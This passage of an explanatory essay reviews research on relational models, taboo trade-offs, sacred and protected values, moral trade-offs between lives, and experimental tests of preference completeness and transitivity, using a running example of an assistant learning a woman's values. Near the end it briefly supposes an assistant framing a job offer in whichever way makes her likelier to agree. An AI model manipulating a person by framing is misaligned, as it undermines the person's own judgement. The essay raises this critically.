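In another pair of studies, Nick Haslam and Fiske asked American students and non-students to rate how similar their relationships with 20 acquaintances were, and later to sort 20 others into any groups they liked. The most common rating was 0, for "not at all similar", and the relationships formed distinct clumps. This suggests that people think in types of relationship rather than degrees of closeness or power. The four models predicted the groups better than two rival theories did. But two other theories, one about what people expect of social roles and one about the kinds of resources they exchange, also predicted them well, and Fiske reports only that they did no better than his own.

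Fiske calls the support from the 19 studies "strong and unequivocal", which seems too generous. He or Haslam was involved in all the studies he describes, and because of the tie with two rivals, the sorting results are clearer evidence for distinct types than for these particular four. The studies also test how people classify acquaintances, not how they weigh them against each other. If Mara calls her landlord by her dentist's name, that is some evidence that she puts both in the same category, but it doesn't show whether she can rank a day's pay against a visit to her father.

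Fiske (2025), in *Meaning to Relate*, reports that hundreds of later experiments support the theory. Favre and Sornette (2016), in *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings*, report that attempts to link the models to types of culture have had mixed results. One researcher's data only partly confirmed the expected links, and another group concluded that the models don't correspond one-to-one to social settings. Favre and Sornette explain this by saying that people in every kind of culture can use every model, but each culture applies the models in its own way. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any link between a model and a type of culture would then fit the theory.

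### Four moral motives

In 2011, Tage Rai and Fiske extended the theory to moral judgement. They proposed four motives, one for each model: unity, hierarchy, equality and proportionality. They argued that people judge the same act differently depending on the relationship in which it occurs. In an example from Fiske's 1992 paper, a man tells his adult sister to prepare food for him. This is wrong by the standard of equality matching, but may be perfectly acceptable by the standard of authority ranking. Two cultures can accept both standards and disagree only about which one applies to brothers and sisters.

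The motives can lead to different decisions. Suppose Mara, her brother and a cousin have to divide £60,000 from their grandmother, whom they looked after for one, two and three years respectively. Unity favours giving the money to whoever needs it most. Equality gives each of them £20,000, and proportionality gives them £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000. Hierarchy gives the eldest more but doesn't specify how much more. Fiske thinks this makes authority ranking flexible, but that it can also cause quarrels that the model provides no way to settle.

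An assistant that correctly identified Mara's motive would still have more to learn. Fiske describes a 1985 study in which Törnblom and Jonsson distinguished three kinds of equality (of treatment, results and opportunity) and three kinds of proportional reward (by productivity, effort and ability). These distinctions accounted for most of the variation the researchers could explain in how Swedish nursing students judged fairness. The students' judgements also depended on whether the setting was a football match or a track meet, and whether someone was giving or withholding rewards.

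### Whether there are exactly four

Fiske's main reason for proposing only four modes is that researchers in separate fields kept finding the same four independently. When he first applied his theory to labour, for example, he discovered that Stanley Udy had already surveyed how different societies organise it and had found the four forms that Fiske expected.

Since the models match types of measurement scale, a fifth model might match another type. The measurement theorists Louis Narens and Duncan Luce described one such type, the discrete interval scale, whose unit can change only by fixed steps. For example, one might be allowed to double or halve all the numbers but not to triple them. Fiske knew of no social relationship with this structure and urged researchers to look for one.

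Favre and Sornette took a different approach in earlier work. In any dealing between two parties, each can do the same thing as the other, do something different, or do nothing. From this they derived six categories, matching four to Fiske's models and the other two to using people and ignoring them. They suggest that the four models therefore cover every coordinated relationship. Their argument depends on the matching, which takes some interpretation.

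Even if there are exactly four models of social relations, they don't cover everything people value. Fiske lists hunger, pain, music and a sense of humour among the many other influences on behaviour. Mara may want to move partly because the other city is by the sea and she loves swimming, which has nothing to do with sharing, rank, favours or prices.

### Whether they are innate

Fiske holds that people are born with the four models and learn from their culture when and how to use them. Thomas (2024) makes a similar proposal for the first three models in *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*.

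Thomas reviews experiments that measure where infants look and for how long. In one, a puppet shared an orange slice with one woman and passed a ball back and forth with another. When the puppet showed distress, infants of 8 to 10 months looked first, and for longer, at the woman who had shared the orange, apparently expecting her to respond. They did not expect her to respond to a stranger's distress, so they probably hadn't just concluded that she was kind to everyone.

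In another experiment, 15-month-olds saw one animated character give up an object to another. The infants expected the same character to give way in a dispute over territory, but they didn't expect the winner to prevail over someone new. This suggests they had learned something about the pair and not only about who was stronger. Thomas acknowledges there are fewer studies of equality matching in infants, and that infants might build the models from simpler ideas and a general ability to recognise categories, orders, differences and ratios.

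In the commentary *Relationships do not depend on prior knowledge, instead knowledge develops within relationships*, Aydin and Carpendale (2026) reject the claim of innate knowledge and argue that infants gradually come to understand relationships by taking part in them. Some other commentators consider the innateness claim premature, and some credit infants with broader expectations about harm, fairness and authority.

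Looking times can't easily settle this dispute, because even an eight-month-old baby has had plenty of time to learn who comforts whom. Value learning doesn't depend much on the outcome, since Mara is an adult and the relevant question is whether she judges in these ways now. If people learn the models, though, we might expect more variation between individuals, and an assistant would have more reason to find out how Mara uses them.

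### Whether market pricing is different

Thomas leaves out market pricing and doubts, in a footnote, that it needs to be a separate model. If you mow my lawn in summer and I clear your snow in winter, we seem to be returning favours, which is equality matching. But to count the two jobs as equal, we seem to need a common measure, which is market pricing.

There are other reasons to set market pricing apart. Fiske notes that no other species trades at fixed rates and that some isolated hunter-gatherer societies may not use market pricing at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the other three modes are innate but market pricing is not. According to Fiske, as of 2025 nobody had designed a study of whether infants understand market pricing before they can speak.

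Thomas's example doesn't quite show that the two models are the same. The neighbours may be following a local custom that one job counts for the other, without measuring anything. As Fiske says, cultures differ in what they count as an equal return, such as whether a hamburger is enough in return for a filet mignon. But if one neighbour complains that clearing the snow takes twice as long, they will probably start talking about rates. So people can sometimes move from favours to rates fairly easily, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to put different values on one scale.

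For that purpose, the most important difference is that people who use market pricing usually compare options by putting everything relevant on a single scale of value, which is called commensuration. This makes it look as if any system that maximises a single score must treat Mara's whole life as a market.

### Maximising without ratios

Fiske and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy encourage this impression. Fiske writes that complex maximising across different kinds of things always involves market pricing and a ratio scale. The encyclopedia claims that talk of maximising utility makes no sense without a ratio scale, because the maximum corresponds to 100%.

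This is a mistake. We can find the hottest day of the week if we know only which days were hotter than which. The answer is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, although neither scale has a true zero and "100% of the maximum temperature" means nothing on either. Likewise, if Mara knows what each option will bring, she needs only an ordinal scale to choose the best one. If her options are gambles, the interval scale from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is enough.

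Judging by ratios can conflict with maximising. Suppose Mara can work a two-hour shift for £60 or a six-hour shift for £120, and each free hour is worth £10 to her. The short shift pays £30 an hour and the long one £20, so she would choose the short shift if she attended only to the rate. But after subtracting the value of her time, the long shift leaves her £60 better off and the short one only £40, so she would choose the long shift if she were maximising her total gain. Fiske stressed in 2025 that market pricing need not involve maximising utility.

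So having a utility function doesn't show that Mara uses market pricing. She could still reasonably object to a cost-benefit analysis that puts a price on each visit.

### From four modes to incommensurable values

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the theory strongly suggests value pluralism, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that different traditions produce incommensurable values. The encyclopedia uses "incommensurable" to mean that people can't reconcile the values and have no objective way to judge between them. Such disagreements between cultures matter for a system that serves many people. But two people whose values are irreconcilable in this sense may each have a complete ranking of their own options, so it doesn't follow that a single number can't represent one person's values.

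The match with scales does not rule out representing Mara's judgements with a score that has meaningful differences, because richer scales contain the information in poorer ones. Fiske makes this point about the models, and the encyclopedia notes that we can work out a ranking from measurements on an interval scale but not the reverse. If Mara thinks about her family in categories and about authority in ranks, we can record family members as 1 and everyone else as 0, and three ranks as 3, 2 and 1, without losing any information.

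As with the averaged letter grades, a system may use information that the ranking doesn't contain. Suppose an assistant gives requests from Mara's father a 3, requests from her boss a 2 and requests from a junior colleague a 1. If it adds the 2 and the 1, it will conclude that her boss and the colleague together count for as much as her father. The numbers represent the ranking correctly, but the ranking doesn't support that conclusion.

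A more serious difficulty is that none of the models contains a rate of exchange with the others. Mara can use equality matching to work out that she is three visits behind, and market pricing to work out that the new job pays 20% more, but neither model gives her a way to decide whether the raise makes up for being behind on visits. Fiske says researchers know little about the general principles by which people combine the models.

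People often don't need such a rate, because they use different models for different parts of an activity, as at the formal dinner, or use one model inside another. In the encyclopedia's examples, a judge can set a proportionate punishment only because she has authority, and a restaurant customer can give a waiter orders only because he is paying. People within a society also tend to agree on which model applies. At the dinner, nobody needs to weigh payment against rank, because everyone knows that guests don't buy their seats. An assistant could learn many of these customs as rules about when each consideration counts, and a utility function can include such rules if the outcomes describe the situation in enough detail.

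The job offer is harder because it falls under several models at once and no custom settles which should prevail. Even so, Mara may be able to rank her options. For example, she might prefer dividing her grandmother's money equally to dividing it in proportion to care, and prefer either to giving it all to the eldest. Each division reflects a different model, but her ranking has no gap. So the lack of an exchange rate in the theory doesn't show that Mara can't compare such options. It does make preferential gaps more likely, and where she has them, a set of utility functions represents her better than a single one.

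The models could also cause trouble for a utility function without creating any gaps. Fiske holds that a person applies only one model at a time to a given aspect of a relationship. Mara might prefer the job while comparing salaries and prefer to stay while eating dinner at her father's house. Each preference is definite, but the two conflict. We could restore a utility function by including her frame of mind in the description of each outcome, but she would hardly count having just looked at a payslip as a reason to move. Asking her again with both the salary and the visits in view might reveal a settled preference, or show that she doesn't have one yet.

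## Trade-offs people refuse and trade-offs they make

Mara may object to considering the salary and the visits together. If the assistant asks how much money would make up for a missed visit, she may find the question insulting as well as difficult. If she refuses to answer, the assistant has no exchange rate between money and visits, but she may still be able to weigh visits against other things. People refuse some exchanges at any price and accept others in which more is at stake, so the assistant needs to find out exactly what she is refusing.

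### Why some exchanges offend

A taboo trade-off is an exchange that people condemn because it sets a price on something they believe should not have one. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, explain such reactions by combining Fiske's four models of social relations with Tetlock's research on conflicts between values. They argue that people resist some comparisons because they have no experience or custom to guide them, and others because making the comparison at all seems wrong. They quote Raz, who writes that it is "impoverishing" to compare the value of a marriage with an increase in salary. On this view, someone who works out a price for a friendship shows that he isn't a true friend, however high the price. This objection goes beyond the claim that friendship and money share no common unit, because it would apply even if they did.

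Comparisons are easier when everything falls under the same model. If Mara compares the rent, moving costs and commuting for two job offers, the sums may be tedious, but they won't shock anyone. Comparisons cause trouble when people judge something that belongs under one model in terms of another. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a mother who will nurse her sick child only if he signs a contract to pay her $30 an hour, with interest, when he turns 21. In a milder case, a woman who wants to join a car pool as its fifth member proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because her Mercedes is more comfortable than the other cars. The others take turns and don't calculate rates, so they find her proposal odd and slightly offensive, though they may have done similar sums when they bought their own cars.

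How strongly people react depends on which models are involved and the direction of the crossing. People usually react worst when someone applies market pricing to a relationship of communal sharing. They mind the reverse much less, and may even find it nice. Mara's relatives would be appalled if her father charged her for Sunday lunch, but nobody would be offended if a mechanic repaired her father's car for free. Fiske and Tetlock base this claim on pilot data, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding. They add that an exchange may be taboo in one culture and ordinary in another.

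Scarce resources often force officials to make these trade-offs anyway. Fiske and Tetlock argue that officials avoid blame by delaying the decision, passing it to someone else or describing it vaguely, and that reasoning openly about the trade-off is probably the worst political strategy. If so, officials' public statements about money and lives are poor evidence of how they weigh the two.

Tetlock and colleagues tested reactions to taboo trade-offs in experiments published in 2000. They called a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and rules out any comparison with ordinary values. As Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues summarise the results, participants who read proposals to trade sacred values for money responded with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", or acts that reaffirm their commitment to the value. The cleansing fits the idea that even considering the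 exchange does some damage.

Wording can weaken the outrage, though. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with such trades when someone presents them as routine or as tragic trade-offs, which set one sacred value against another. A hospital closing a ward may face fewer protests if it says it is moving nurses to where they will save more lives than if it says it is saving £1 million.

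### Offers that made a deal worse

*Reframing Sacred Values* points out that many of the early experiments relied on American college student volunteers. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) instead surveyed people with a direct stake in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

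All the participants opposed compromise on the issues. The researchers counted participants as holding a sacred value if they also rejected any exchange, however great the benefit to their people. By this measure, the Land of Israel was sacred to 46% of the settlers. Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return were both sacred to 54% of the students, and the right of return was sacred to about 80% of the refugees.

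The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal to respond to. The basic version demanded a painful concession. Of the other two, one added a material benefit and the other added a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Version | Deal for settlers | Deal for Palestinian students |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
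| With a benefit | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years |
| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claims to a right of return, which is sacred to them | Israel also declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to add no material benefit. In every version of the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation would have had no practical effect.

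As an economist would expect, the extra benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among participants without a sacred value. Among those with a sacred value, it increased both. Symbolic concessions calmed this second group. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust (a factor of 0.52), cut the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by three quarters, and roughly halved the odds that a refugee would respond with joy to news of a suicide attack. Multiplying the odds by 0.52 would lower a 50% chance to 34%, and cutting them by three quarters would lower it to 20%. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

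A weighted sum of land, money and peace can't explain the reaction to the benefits, because with any positive weight on money, a payment should make the deal better. Strict priority can't explain it either, because someone who always put land first and money second would still rather lose the land with a payment than without one. These participants seem to have cared about what accepting the deal would mean. In an interview that Ginges and colleagues cite, the Hamas leader Ghazi Hamad asked for an Israeli apology for 1948, "and then we can talk" about negotiating over the right of return.

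However, the study measured anger and support for violence, not which outcome people would choose. A settler could be furious at an offer of money and still prefer to have the money if the land were lost anyway. Participants may also have resented the offer as an attempt to buy them. If so, they resented more than offers of cash, because in some deals the added benefit was a life free of war or violence, and these deals backfired too.

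In an essay published by the Library of Social Science (2018), Atran reports that material incentives can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. He did this research with Ginges and Medin, two of his co-authors on the 2007 study, so it extends the finding to more groups but doesn't independently confirm it.

### How firm the refusals are

Baron and Spranca (1997) study values that resist trade-offs, particularly with money, in *Protected Values*. They propose that these values come from rules about actions, and that people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its consequences. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes some evidence for this. People with a protected value for forests say that they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference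 to the forests. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one, which is hard to explain if they are judging by the number of trees lost.

Baron and Leshner suspected that people who say "never" haven't thought very hard about possible benefits. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions and asked whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. In 57% of cases, the students said no benefit would be enough. The figure ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. The students managed this for about half of those actions but changed only 10% of their "never" answers.

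The many students who said "never" but could think of an exception weren't necessarily confused. Baron and Leshner mention an argument, common among utilitarians, that people should follow some rules without exception because they are bad at recognising the real exceptions. Most political terrorists, for example, believe they are serving a greater good, and in hindsight almost none were. Mara might refuse any payment to skip a visit because she knows she would otherwise talk herself into skipping one every month. She could follow such a rule without thinking a visit is worth more than any amount of money.

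People also expressed protected values less often when Baron and Leshner made the violation smaller or less probable. When two protected values conflicted, people resolved the conflict much as they did conflicts between ordinary values, though they tended to feel that such conflicts don't happen in reality. Baron and Leshner conclude that someone who calls a value absolute seems to have in mind a violation of a certain size and probability. If that is right, many of these people don't have strict priorities, because someone with a strict priority would refuse even a tiny risk of violating it.

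People's apparent willingness to make trade-offs also depends on how researchers ask the question. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reports that people with protected values seemed insensitive to the amount of harm under one method of measuring preferences, but not under another. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected how much they approved of a harmful decision when they judged it on its own. When they judged both options side by side, the total harm influenced them, and it no longer mattered whether someone did the harm or allowed it.

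But some refusals may be more stable than ordinary preferences. In an experiment in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, describing environmental choices in terms of good or bad outcomes strongly affected people with few protected values but didn't affect people with strong ones. To find out whether Mara's refusal is this stable, the assistant could ask whether she would accept a small chance of missing a visit, or would miss one for a reason other than money.

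### Weighing lives against lives

Most of these studies set something precious against money or another material benefit. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people to weigh lives against lives. In their story, country A is certain to win a war against country B. It can fight only B's army, or it can also bomb civilians, which would make B surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die without bombing, and almost none will die if A kills 4 million civilians. At intermediate levels of bombing, every four civilian deaths save about six soldiers. Participants chose what they felt was morally right.

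The usual dilemmas in this field offer only two extreme options, such as pushing a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers or letting the five die. *Robots in the moral loop* observes that such yes-or-no questions don't show how people make finer trade-offs. The psychologist Joshua Greene explains people's answers by a conflict between reasoning, which favours saving the most lives, and an emotional alarm against harming innocent people. He and Fiery Cushman suggested that the alarm is non-negotiable and called for a test. If they were right, people offered a compromise in the war dilemma should still choose one of the extremes.

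The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online. Each answered 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers, and 15 of these versions allowed a compromise. They answered all 21 once for a war in which the civilians had opposed the fighting and the soldiers were conscripts, and again for a war in which either the civilians had supported the fighting or the soldiers had volunteered.

Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise in at least one of the two wars. These choices were rarely accidental, since 85% of those who compromised in a given war did so at least three times. Participants also thought A should save a larger share of soldiers when each civilian death would save more soldiers.

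Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's answers fitted a single function of civilians spared and soldiers saved, on which saving more of either is always better. Two of their versions show how answers can fail this test:

1. In one version, 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians are at risk. A participant spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, although she could have saved all 7 million soldiers by sparing no civilians.
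2. In the other, 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians are at risk. She spares no civilians and saves 6 million soldiers, although she could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers.

Her first answer ranks "1 and 3" above "0 and 7", and therefore above "0 and 6". Her second ranks "0 and 6" above "1 and 4", and therefore above "1 and 3". No such function fits both answers. In economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out these contradictions, including indirect ones that run through several answers. A person could violate it up to 152 times over the 21 versions. The table gives the results for the war with unwilling civilians and soldiers, along with those of simulated participants.

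| Who answered | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from what participants chose in that version | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

People who always chose the same extreme pass the consistency test automatically, so the row for those who compromised is the most informative. Those who compromised were more consistent than simulated people who made a single mistake.

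For the average answers, the researchers fitted a formula that is very close to

rightness = √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

where w is the weight on civilians. The square roots let the formula favour a compromise, as they did for Mara's split between career and family. The weight on civilians was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. In the version with 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians, a weight of 0.61 favours sparing about 2 million civilians and saving about 3 million soldiers. If the soldiers are volunteers, the formula favours sparing about 2.9 million civilians and saving only 1.6 million soldiers.

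Guzmán and colleagues infer that the mind builds a temporary function for each situation. But their results would fit one permanent function equally well if its description of an outcome included who had been willing to fight, just as a description of Mara's Sunday can include her promise.

Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that no version of it explains why the compromises are so consistent. That challenge is fair, but Guzmán and colleagues go too far in claiming that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. Someone who always chose the midpoint between the extremes would also be consistent, because the midpoint maximises the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. The average participant didn't follow this rule, or the share of soldiers saved would have stayed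 at half. But some individuals may have, and the answers are stronger evidence of consistency than of any particular mental process.

The experiment is good evidence that many people can weigh conflicting moral values as if on one scale, even when innocent lives are at stake. It doesn't show that they could do the same with lives and money, which nobody had to compare. In Tetlock's terms, the war dilemma is a tragic trade-off, not a taboo one. Participants also had to choose an option each time, so someone who couldn't rank two of them had no way to say so. The story also gave an exact exchange rate between soldiers and civilians. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making*, an eye-tracking study from 2025, notes that real situations offer nothing so explicit, so it's uncertain whether and how far people make such trade-offs in ordinary life.

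### Putting the taboo into the outcome

Mara once postponed a Sunday visit so she could see a favourite band. Another time, she sold her ticket for the same band for £80 and stayed at home. Now a colleague offers her £80 to skip a visit and wait at her flat for his parcel, and she refuses. If the outcomes are "concert", "visit" and "at home with £80", her preferences are circular. She prefers the concert to the visit, the £80 to the concert, and the visit to the £80. Asking Mara to put a price on a visit could insult her, so an assistant might instead infer the price from her first two choices. It would then wrongly predict that she would accept the colleague's offer.

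A utility function can represent all three choices if it treats money for a ticket and money for a visit as different outcomes.

| How Mara spends Sunday | Utility |
|---|---|
| At home, with £80 for the ticket | 4 |
| At the concert | 3 |
| With her father | 2 |
| At home, with £80 for skipping the visit | 1 |

This is the same approach as adding regret to Allais's lotteries, and it has good support here. Mara would say that she has a reason to refuse the money because it is payment for a visit, so that detail passes Broome's test. Baron and Spranca's account also implies that people care about taking part in the sale itself. The same approach works for the peace deals, where giving up land for a payment can have lower utility than giving it up without payment.

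But then the assistant can no longer learn anything about this offer from Mara's choices about concerts. If every kind of exchange needs its own entry, the function only records her answers, much like the function that fits the twitching creature.

As a compromise between these extremes, the assistant could learn a general penalty for taking money in place of something she owes her family. After seeing her turn down the £80, it could predict that she would also refuse to be paid for missing her father's birthday. Fiske and Tetlock's hypothesis about direction would help set the penalty, because it suggests a large one when a price enters a communal relationship and little or none when generosity enters a commercial one.

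An AI system could also label some values as taboos and others as mere preferences. A utility function can produce the refusals without these labels, which would be pointless if they didn't affect what the system infers or does. But they could well help it generalise from a few refusals, because people treat the two kinds of value very differently, especially in dealings with one another. Getting the categories right is harder. Programmers who wrote them by hand would probably get many wrong, and if the system learned its own, it would be difficult to check whether they captured what matters to people.

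Even with the right categories, the system must determine when the penalty applies. The new job pays more and means half as many visits. Mara could see it as selling every second visit for a higher salary, or as a career move that will let her pay for her father's care when he needs it. Both descriptions are accurate, and on Tetlock's evidence she may well reject the job under the first and accept it under the second. A function that penalises the sale of visits can't choose between the descriptions, because its score for the job depends on which one is used. If the assistant chose whichever description made her more likely to agree, it would be acting like the officials who hide their trade-offs to escape blame.

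## Tests of whether a person's choices follow one scale

If Mara's answer about the job depends on how someone describes it, she may have no settled ranking for the assistant to learn. We can't learn from the war dilemma how common that is, because participants had to choose. Other researchers have tested directly for completeness, which rules out preferential gaps, and transitivity, which rules out circles of preferences. They mostly used small gambles for money, where a single scale is most likely to fit.

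### Leaving the choice to chance

A single choice can't reveal a preferential gap, so *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) tests for a pattern of choices that complete preferences shouldn't produce.

Their participants chose 21 times between two urns, each holding 100 balls, each red or black, and won €15 if a ball of their colour came out. They knew the contents of urn A, which changed five balls at a time from all red to all black. Urn B stayed the same, and only a colleague who took no other part in the experiment knew its contents. Participants could also say they were indifferent, in which case a random device picked one of the urns with equal chances.

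Suppose Mara bets on red and treats urn B as a 40% chance of winning. She should choose urn A when it holds more than 40 red balls, choose urn B when urn A holds fewer, and be indifferent only at exactly 40. But if she can only say that the chance is between 33% and 47%, she can't rank the urns when urn A holds 35, 40 or 45 red balls, and she may leave all three choices to the device. A person with complete preferences should give the middle answer at most once, so giving it several times suggests a gap in the person's preferences.

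Among the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48% gave the middle answer at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 others who made a plainly worse choice in the first or last row, such as taking urn B over a certain win, but including them gave similar results. In another version, a sure payment of €7.50 replaced urn B, and 90% gave the middle answer at most once. People who were careless or ignored small differences should have given it repeatedly in that version too.

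Someone with complete preferences might also give the middle answer, because leaving the choice to chance makes her winnings depend less on an urn she can't see into. A further experiment in Cettolin and Riedl (2019), *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, separates this explanation from gaps in preferences. Of the people whose choices had not fitted the standard models, about half behaved as if they had gaps and about a third as if they liked randomising. The rest fitted both explanations. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear evidence of gaps.

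Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed a test to identify which choices a broad range of complete preferences would allow. They find choices that none of these preferences would allow, and conclude that people randomise because they are indifferent, because they want to hedge, and because they can't rank the options.

### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people recruited online directly whether they could rank pairs of gambles. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 if the word was a verb and $9 if it wasn't.

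People may answer carelessly if nothing depends on their answers, but paying them the gamble they pick would force them to pick one even when they can't rank the pair. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them in a new case. The algorithm would not use any pair marked "I don't know". This gave participants a reason to rank the pairs they could and to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing on the rest.

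Thirty-nine percent of participants used the "don't know" answer at least once, and those who did used it for an average of 3.3 pairs out of 50. Over all participants, it made up 2 to 3% of answers. To check that people understood the "don't know" answer, Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 new participants some gambles with hidden amounts, written here as x and y.

| Pair of gambles | Ranked one higher | Exactly the same | Don't know |
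|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or x, against $14 or x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $14 or y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Two gambles with payoffs given by complicated formulas | 39–46% | 6–11% | 48–51% |

These people clearly weren't answering at random, and they didn't confuse a tie with being unable to rank. But hiding the amounts produced ignorance, which is different from a gap in their preferences. Someone who had an exact preference but couldn't work out what it was would also say "I don't know how I rank them." So the answers fit both the view that Mara hesitates because she doesn't know which option is better and the views on which there is nothing to know.

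When Nielsen and Rigotti told other participants the exact probabilities, 37% still used the "don't know" answer. The researchers infer that the imprecision is mostly in people's tastes, here how much risk they want to take, and not in their beliefs about the odds. Aumann's set of utility functions describes a person with imprecise tastes.

Each participant also went through the same pairs with only two answers available. In 14% of the cases where people ranked one gamble higher with all four answers available, they picked the other when they had only two. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they are unaware of, in which case 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. That figure means very little, because if everyone made a mistake 14% of the time, only about one person in a thousand would get through 45 pairs without a reversal.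 People reversed themselves most often on the pairs that others said they couldn't rank (a correlation of about 0.8), which is more interesting, but near-ties would also be hard to rank and easy to get wrong.

A complete ranking does little harm for predicting choices between simple gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti say that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in that setting. But forced choices are less reliable as a record of what people judge better. Circular choices made up 4.0% of the forced answers and 1.7% of the freely given strict preferences (3.3% with ties included). People also had more trouble with gambles that were very different from each other, and in the version with hidden amounts and formulas, 76% used the "don't know" answer at least once. Mara's two lives differ far more than any of these gambles, so the low rate of gaps in people's rankings of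 gambles is poor evidence that she can rank those lives.

Experiments without gambles also find gaps in people's preferences. In one that Nielsen and Rigotti describe, 35% of participants paid a small fee to put off choosing between headsets. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), most people who defer choices depart from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating, and are not especially inconsistent when they do choose. Transitive but incomplete preferences explain most of these people's choices better than complete preferences do. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let people select several options at once and compared their choices with three models of stable preferences, which allowed for ties, gaps or both. Nearly 60% of participants fitted at least one of the models well, but many fitted none.

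### Choices that run in a circle

The classic evidence against transitivity comes from a 1969 paper by Amos Tversky. He used five gambles in which every increase in the prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. Someone who ignores small differences in probability, as Mara did with the three pharmacies, will choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the two extremes. Tversky selected eight people who seemed prone to this from 18 volunteers. He showed them each pair 20 times, mixed with other gambles, and counted a person as preferring whichever gamble she picked more than half the time. Some of them had circular preferences by this measure.

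In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to the counting. They describe a professor who teaches in three buildings and always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

A person choosing among three places might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices would count as circular under Tversky's measure, even though on any given day she ranks the places by distance and only the distances change from day to day.

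A changing order can't explain everything, however. Suppose another professor picks A over B on 90% of occasions and B over C on 90%. He must hold both preferences on at least 80% of occasions, and if he is transitive he also prefers A to C on all of those. If he picks A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can account for it. In general, a person whose order varies but is always transitive must satisfy

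P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for any three options. The first professor's total is exactly 1 and the second's is 1.1. With five options or fewer, and no ties or gaps in the person's order, inequalities of this form are all that transitivity requires of the choice frequencies.

Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also re-analysed 107 sets of answers pooled across participants and found four significant violations. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they hadn't screened. Each made 818 choices, some between cash gambles and some between gambles for prizes such as 40 film rentals. Of the 54 sets of answers (three for each student), two violated the inequalities significantly, about as many as a test with a 5% error rate would produce by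 chance. Both came from the same student. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77% of simulated violations.

The results remove most of the evidence for circular preferences, but they don't show that people's preferences are transitive. Imagine someone who, two thirds of the time, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest of the time has the opposite preferences. Her preferences are never transitive, yet she chooses with the same frequencies as the first professor. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might fit their data, but favor transitive orders as the simpler explanation.

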